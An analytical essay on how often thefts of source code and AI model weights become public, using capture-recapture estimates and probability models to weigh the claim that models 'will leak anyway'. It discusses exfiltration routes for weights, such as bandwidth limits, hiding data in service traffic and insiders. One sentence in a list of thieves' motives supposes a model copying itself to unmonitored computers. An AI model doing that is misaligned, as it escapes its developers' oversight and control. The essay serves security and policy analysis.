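Biologists have a way of counting animals they can't see, called capture-recapture. Suppose that someone catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later, 10 of the next 50 fish caught have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, and the lake holds about 500. In general:

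total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both lists

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to Dutch companies attacked between 2019 and 2022. For companies with more than 50 employees, the police knew of 123 attacks and leak sites listed 40, with 24 on both lists. The simple formula estimates the total as 123 × 40 / 24, or 205 attacks.

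That formula works only if getting onto one list doesn't change the chance of getting onto the other. A company whose name is already on a leak site has less to lose by going to the police. If many companies reason this way, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Meurs and colleagues therefore added a third list, from a company that helps victims recover, and used a statistical model that lets some of the lists depend on one another. They estimated that there were 356 attacks, of which the three lists together had recorded 145.

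The correction lowers the public share from 28 percent to 11 percent, because the 40 attacks listed on leak sites are divided by the estimated total instead of the 145 known attacks. Other versions of the model that Meurs and colleagues tried give totals between 328 and 588, which would put the share between 7 and 12 percent. They thought the highest total was unreliable because unstable data on small companies had distorted it. They also rejected their own estimate for the small companies.

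The method would not work with the public record of stolen code and weights. The obvious lists to compare are press reports of leaks and court cases against thieves. None of the insider thefts described earlier appears on both, because the two lists record different kinds of theft, so the formula would divide by zero.

Insurers, police forces and the firms that clean up after break-ins have better lists, which include thefts that never reached the press, but they keep them private. They could compare encrypted lists of victims, without revealing any names, and probably estimate how much source code criminals steal. They still could not count thefts that no victim has noticed, and spy agencies try to keep their thefts unnoticed.

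### Ranges for each kind of thief

The following ranges are judgements based on few cases, and all of them assume some value for b.

In 13 of the 34 thefts, the thieves seem to have wanted to get attention, take revenge or simply share what they had. The stolen material became public in nine of these cases and partly public in three, so the raw share is 69 to 92 percent. If outsiders hear of at least half the thefts by such people in which the material stays private, the true share is at least 53 percent. A range of 50 to 90 percent is defensible, though outsiders inferred several of the motives from the release itself.

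Four in five known code thefts by extortionists ended in public release. Applying the 20 percent reporting rate from Hive to the thefts that didn't end in release lowers the share to 44 percent. For Hive, the share was 18 to 25 percent after adjusting for attacks without theft, and there are reasons to expect a higher share for code. These figures suggest a share between 15 and 50 percent.

None of the five thefts that fit ordinary espionage led to a public copy, and neither did any of the five insider cases with a named suspect. Five cases are weak evidence on their own, because even if 45 percent of known thefts ended in release, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in five. But if outsiders hear of only a tenth of the private thefts, 45 percent of known cases corresponds to about 8 percent of all thefts. An estimate of "below 10 percent" is therefore reasonable for both groups.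 The share for states is probably well below that, given what RAND's experts said about how few advanced attacks ever become publicly known. Counting the Shadow Brokers as a Russian operation would make the state share one in six among known cases, or about 2 percent after the same correction.

| Kind of thief | Known thefts | Became public | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention, revenge or to share | 13 | 9, and 3 in part | 50 to 90 percent |
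| Extortionist | 5 | 4 | 15 to 50 percent |
| Seller without a ransom demand | 2 | None | No number |
| Insider with a named suspect | 5 | None | Below 10 percent |
| State | 5 | None | Below 10 percent |

Two sales are too few for any estimate, especially since a successful private sale is exactly what outsiders don't see.

For all thefts together, the raw share that ends in public release is 53 to 68 percent. That falls to between 36 and 51 percent if outsiders hear of half the private thefts, to between 10 and 17 percent if they hear of a tenth, and to 1 or 2 percent if they hear of one in a hundred. The public share is therefore probably below half, but how far below depends almost entirely on how many thefts by states and insiders outsiders never hear about.

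No estimate for model weights is defensible. The list contains three such thefts, NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu, and all three became public. This makes q 100 percent, and the formula returns 100 percent whatever the value of b, because it only scales up the number of known private thefts, which is zero. But if outsiders have a 10 percent chance of hearing of each private theft, there would be a 5 percent chance that they had heard of none even if 28 had occurred. The public share would then be 3 in 31, or about 10 percent, so the evidence is consistent with any share from about 10 to 100 percent.

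## What the record says about the claim that models will leak anyway

People who say that models will leak anyway may mean that rival states will steal a powerful model whatever its developer does, so secrecy fails against them. Or they may mean that everybody will eventually get the model, so the developer might as well publish it. The share of thefts that become public is probably below half for thefts in general and unknown for models. That share matters a great deal to the second claim but hardly at all to the first, which requires only one private theft.

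### What Zuckerberg argued, and when

Mark Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024 is the best-known statement of the first claim. He wrote that rival states are good at espionage and that models are easy to steal because they fit on a thumb drive. He was right about the size, though the hard part is getting the files onto the drive. The largest model Meta released that month took up about 820 gigabytes, and shops sell thumb drives that hold a terabyte.

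His warning that the best models would end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries assumes that thieves keep stolen models private. If stolen models usually appeared on torrent sites, the adversaries' advantage would not last long, so his argument is strongest if only a small share of stolen models become public.

Mark Zuckerberg has since stopped making this claim. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would bring new dangers, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Around that time Meta turned to models it could keep to itself and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

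In August 2026 Zuckerberg published another long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which again supports open models but doesn't mention theft. It is mainly about the balance of power. Zuckerberg wrote that if one person had an AI that was superb at hacking, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. He described the most dangerous scenario as one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

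That fear makes sense only if laboratories can keep their models from most people. It is consistent with the 2024 essay if laboratories can keep models from the public but not from spies. In that case, however, the essay doesn't show that publishing a model changes nothing.

### The comparison with Unix

*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, by the security engineer Alec Muffett, comes closer to the second claim. It responds to RAND's report on how to protect weights. Muffett considers the report's advice sensible for something like a company's staff records but useless for leading AI models. His main comparison is with Unix, an operating system whose source code belonged to the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T and other suppliers gave it to them under severe restrictions. People largely ignored these, and programmers passed copies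 around for some twenty years. Around 1995, Linux, a free system that works much like Unix, became a serious replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix died out.

This history supports the second claim less than it first appears to. By Muffett's account, programmers hoarded the Unix code and gained influence from having it, which they couldn't have done if anyone could get it. The public finally got a free system because other programmers wrote a new one. Unix is therefore good evidence that free competitors can catch up with secret software, but not that thieves publish what they take. AT&T had also given the code to many universities, as Meta later did with LLaMA, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their weights on computers that they or their partners control.

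Muffett also compares models with cryptography and with copied music and films. A method of encryption is an idea that fits in a textbook, and everyone who bought a CD had a complete copy to share. A model that people can only use over the internet doesn't fit in a textbook, and its users have no copy to share. He also notes that less than two years after LLaMA leaked, people were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. That was presumably a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had published its weights deliberately.

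### Can a developer keep a state out?

The first claim may well be true. State hackers took code from F5 and kept it private, and outsiders cannot rule out that a government already has a leading American model. Many people who want better security start from the same premise. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most AI laboratories at level 2 or 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. It said that stopping the most capable states requires level 5, which could take five years of research to reach. It called for more investment and government help, whereas Muffett would give up on secrecy.

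Brundage calls people who think states are unstoppable "security doomers". He finds their view reasonable but thinks weights are unusually easy to defend, because they are huge and few people need to copy them. Even a laboratory's own researchers can usually work by sending requests to a model. The owner can therefore limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes, and a thief would need more than 18 days to send it out at 10 megabits per second, even using the whole connection.

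A speed limit on outgoing data wouldn't be enough by itself to protect a popular service. A service that sends a billion answers a day, at 5 kilobytes each, sends 5 terabytes a day, so a thief could hide a model in a few days' traffic. The owner would also have to check that the outgoing data is actually answers. Brundage suggests allowing only certain kinds of data through the cables, and admits that all this is hard and expensive. He is less hopeful about protecting training methods, which an employee can memorize and explain to a new employer in a sentence or two.

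If a state steals the model, secrecy can no longer keep that government from using it for surveillance or war. But it still keeps thousands of strangers from removing the safeguards, as long as the government doesn't share its copy. The government gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, so a thief who wants to keep up would probably have to steal the next model too.

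### The second claim as a product

For a model to become public through theft, somebody has to steal it and the copy then has to get out. If t is the chance that somebody steals the model and s is the public share, the chance of both is

p = t × s

Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being stolen, and a stolen model has a 15 percent chance of becoming public. Then the chance that the model is stolen and becomes public is 7.5 percent. If the developer publishes the model instead, the chance that it becomes public is 100 percent, and anyone can get it on the first day.

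Both inputs are illustrative, since too few thefts of weights are known to estimate s reliably. But p can't be larger than either of its factors. Even if every thief published, a model with a 50 percent chance of being stolen would still have a 50 percent chance of staying private. The second claim is true only if theft and publication are both nearly certain.

A simple comparison shows what a smaller p means for the decision. Suppose that a public copy of the model would do harm H, and that publishing it openly would bring benefits B. Assume that a leaked copy brings none of those benefits, because companies and universities that respect the law stay away from it. A developer who publishes produces B − H, while one who withholds produces −pH on average. Withholding is better when

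B < (1 − p) × H

If p is 7.5 percent, publishing is the better choice only if its benefits are at least 92.5 percent of the harm. If p is 50 percent, the benefits need to be only half of the harm. A possible leak makes withholding less valuable, but withholding is worthless only when p is 100 percent. If the benefits are larger than the harm, the developer should publish even if nobody is trying to steal the model.

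### Repeated thefts and delay

More than one group may try to steal the same model. If each of n groups independently has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and a 15 percent chance of publishing the model if it succeeds, the chance of at least one public copy is 1 − 0.925ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that every group succeeds.

| Groups that try | Each has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model | Each is certain to steal it |
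|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 percent | 15 percent |
| 3 | 21 percent | 39 percent |
| 5 | 32 percent | 56 percent |
| 10 | 54 percent | 80 percent |

This is the best case the product allows for the second claim, since a famous model could easily attract ten groups of hackers. But the groups wouldn't be independent, because if the owner discovers one theft and fixes the vulnerability, the other groups may fail.

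Delay has the opposite effect, because a stolen model that leaks later is public for less of the time that it is dangerous. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose that a withheld model is dangerous mainly during those six months, and that a stolen copy, if it leaks, does so after four. The public would then have it for two of the six months. With a single group of thieves, the chance of a leak is 0.075, so the model would be public for an average of 0.075 × 2 = 0.15 months, or between four and five days, compared with all six months if the developer published it.

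If the stolen copy appears within a week, as LLaMA did, the average rises to about 13 days. If it takes longer than six months, as GTA V's source code did, it adds nothing on this assumption, because people can already download something as good.

Outsiders can check the product of the two probabilities more easily than either one alone, because a public leak of a famous model is hard to miss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offered dozens of models over the internet since Miqu leaked, and there is no known public copy of their private weights. If 40 such models had each had an independent 7.5 percent chance of becoming public by now, we would expect three leaks, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 percent. So 7.5 percent looks a little high for the past three years.

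If leaks were close to inevitable, at least one of these roughly forty models should have become public by now. This test is rough, because models from the same company share the same defences and the newest have had little time to leak. Future thieves may also be better than past ones.

### Who would steal a leading model

One objection to the second claim is that only a very skilled hacker could steal weights from a company like OpenAI, and that such a person would be unlikely to do it just to post them on 4chan. Banerjee's list of motives supports this objection. A thief might want to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons. He might sell it to another country, perhaps for more than $100 million, or use a model that the developer hasn't released to speed up his own AI research. The model might even copy itself to computers where nobody was monitoring it. Only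 the last motive on Banerjee's list, a belief that AI should be open, requires the thief to publish the weights.

Banerjee also doubts that a thief could profit from selling access to a stolen model over the internet. The owner would normally have more chips and lower costs, and could undercut the thief. A thief is therefore unlikely to sell access, which would have been another way for the public to use the model.

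It would be wrong to conclude from one motive in five that a fifth of thefts would end in public release, because the motives aren't equally common. The public share depends on the mix of thieves. If 90 percent of successful thefts are by spies who publish 5 percent of the time, and 10 percent are by people who want attention and publish 70 percent of the time, the overall share is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 11.5 percent

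If the two groups are equally common, it is 37.5 percent.

The objection wrongly assumes that only skilled hackers can get in. People who had been given access leaked LLaMA and Miqu, an angry employee copied the CIA's tools, and teenagers talked their way into some of the largest technology companies. A laboratory can close some of these routes by keeping its weights on a few closely watched computers, but its employees could still leak the weights or be tricked into giving someone access.

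AI may also change who steals models, because it is making hacking easier. Banerjee acknowledges that less capable groups could steal models too if attackers gained a very large advantage over defenders, though he would still worry more about states. These less capable groups would be more likely than states to publish what they stole. The share of thefts that become public could therefore be higher in 2030 than an estimate based on today's thefts.

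### Copies that spread later

People who believe that leaks are inevitable can fairly reply that a stolen copy can do harm without becoming public. The Coruna iPhone tools, for example, seem to have reached criminals through private deals. If criminals are the main worry, a resold model matters nearly as much as a published one. If a model had a 50 percent chance of being stolen, and 15 percent of stolen copies became public while criminals bought another 20 percent, the chance that criminals would get the model would be 17.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent from public release alone.

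A model would probably be harder to resell than an exploit, because the buyer of a very large model also has to pay for hardware to run it. A seller would also have no reason to deal with the many people who would try a free copy out of curiosity or spite.

The defenders are also right that nobody can recall a public copy. A developer has to protect a model for years, and a single failure can make it public. The risk that at least one model gets out also grows with the number of models. If a company withholds ten models over several years, each with a 7.5 percent chance of becoming public, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of them does. Even then, probably only one of the ten would be public, compared with all ten if the company had published them.

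Developers also have a reason to wait, because they can't undo a release if they later discover that the model is better at designing weapons than anyone had realized. If they withhold a model, they can still publish it later, as NovelAI did with its first anime model after 22 months.

Withholding a model may also make theft more likely, since nobody needs to steal a model that is freely available. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be very valuable to a country that is behind in AI. The chance of theft in the formula therefore depends partly on the developer's decision, and it is probably highest for the models that the developer has most reason to withhold. Good security matters more for those models, but even if a state were certain to steal one, the theft would not put it on a public website.

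### Open models that catch up

The best reply on behalf of the second claim is that other developers may soon publish something just as good, without any theft. Linux overtook Unix in much this way. Astral Codex Ten describes an open letter in support of open-weight AI, signed by companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta. The letter's supporters argue that bad people will get open-weight AI regardless, and that good people can use it to defend themselves. Meta's 2026 essay says that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, and it defends distillation.

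Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A company that withholds a model because of its hacking ability should therefore expect to gain only months of safety.

Those months can be very valuable, even to people who favour open models. Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" when he argues against slowing down American companies. Two months would probably also be valuable to somebody repairing a power grid. Alexander, who is neutral about open-weight models, expects closed models to give people about six months to notice a danger and prepare for it. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos for this purpose.

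The six-month gap also exists partly because the leading developers withhold their best models. If they published each one as soon as they finished it, the best open model would be as good as the best closed one, and defenders would get no head start. So the gap isn't evidence that publication makes no difference.

Zuckerberg's own plan for dangerous abilities depends on keeping models private for a while. He wants laboratories to give the US government copies of their models before training ends, along with engineers who can help it find and fix weak points in important systems. This only helps if the government gets the models before everyone else does. Sharing copies would also give more people access to the models, and the government would need to protect them as well as the laboratories do.
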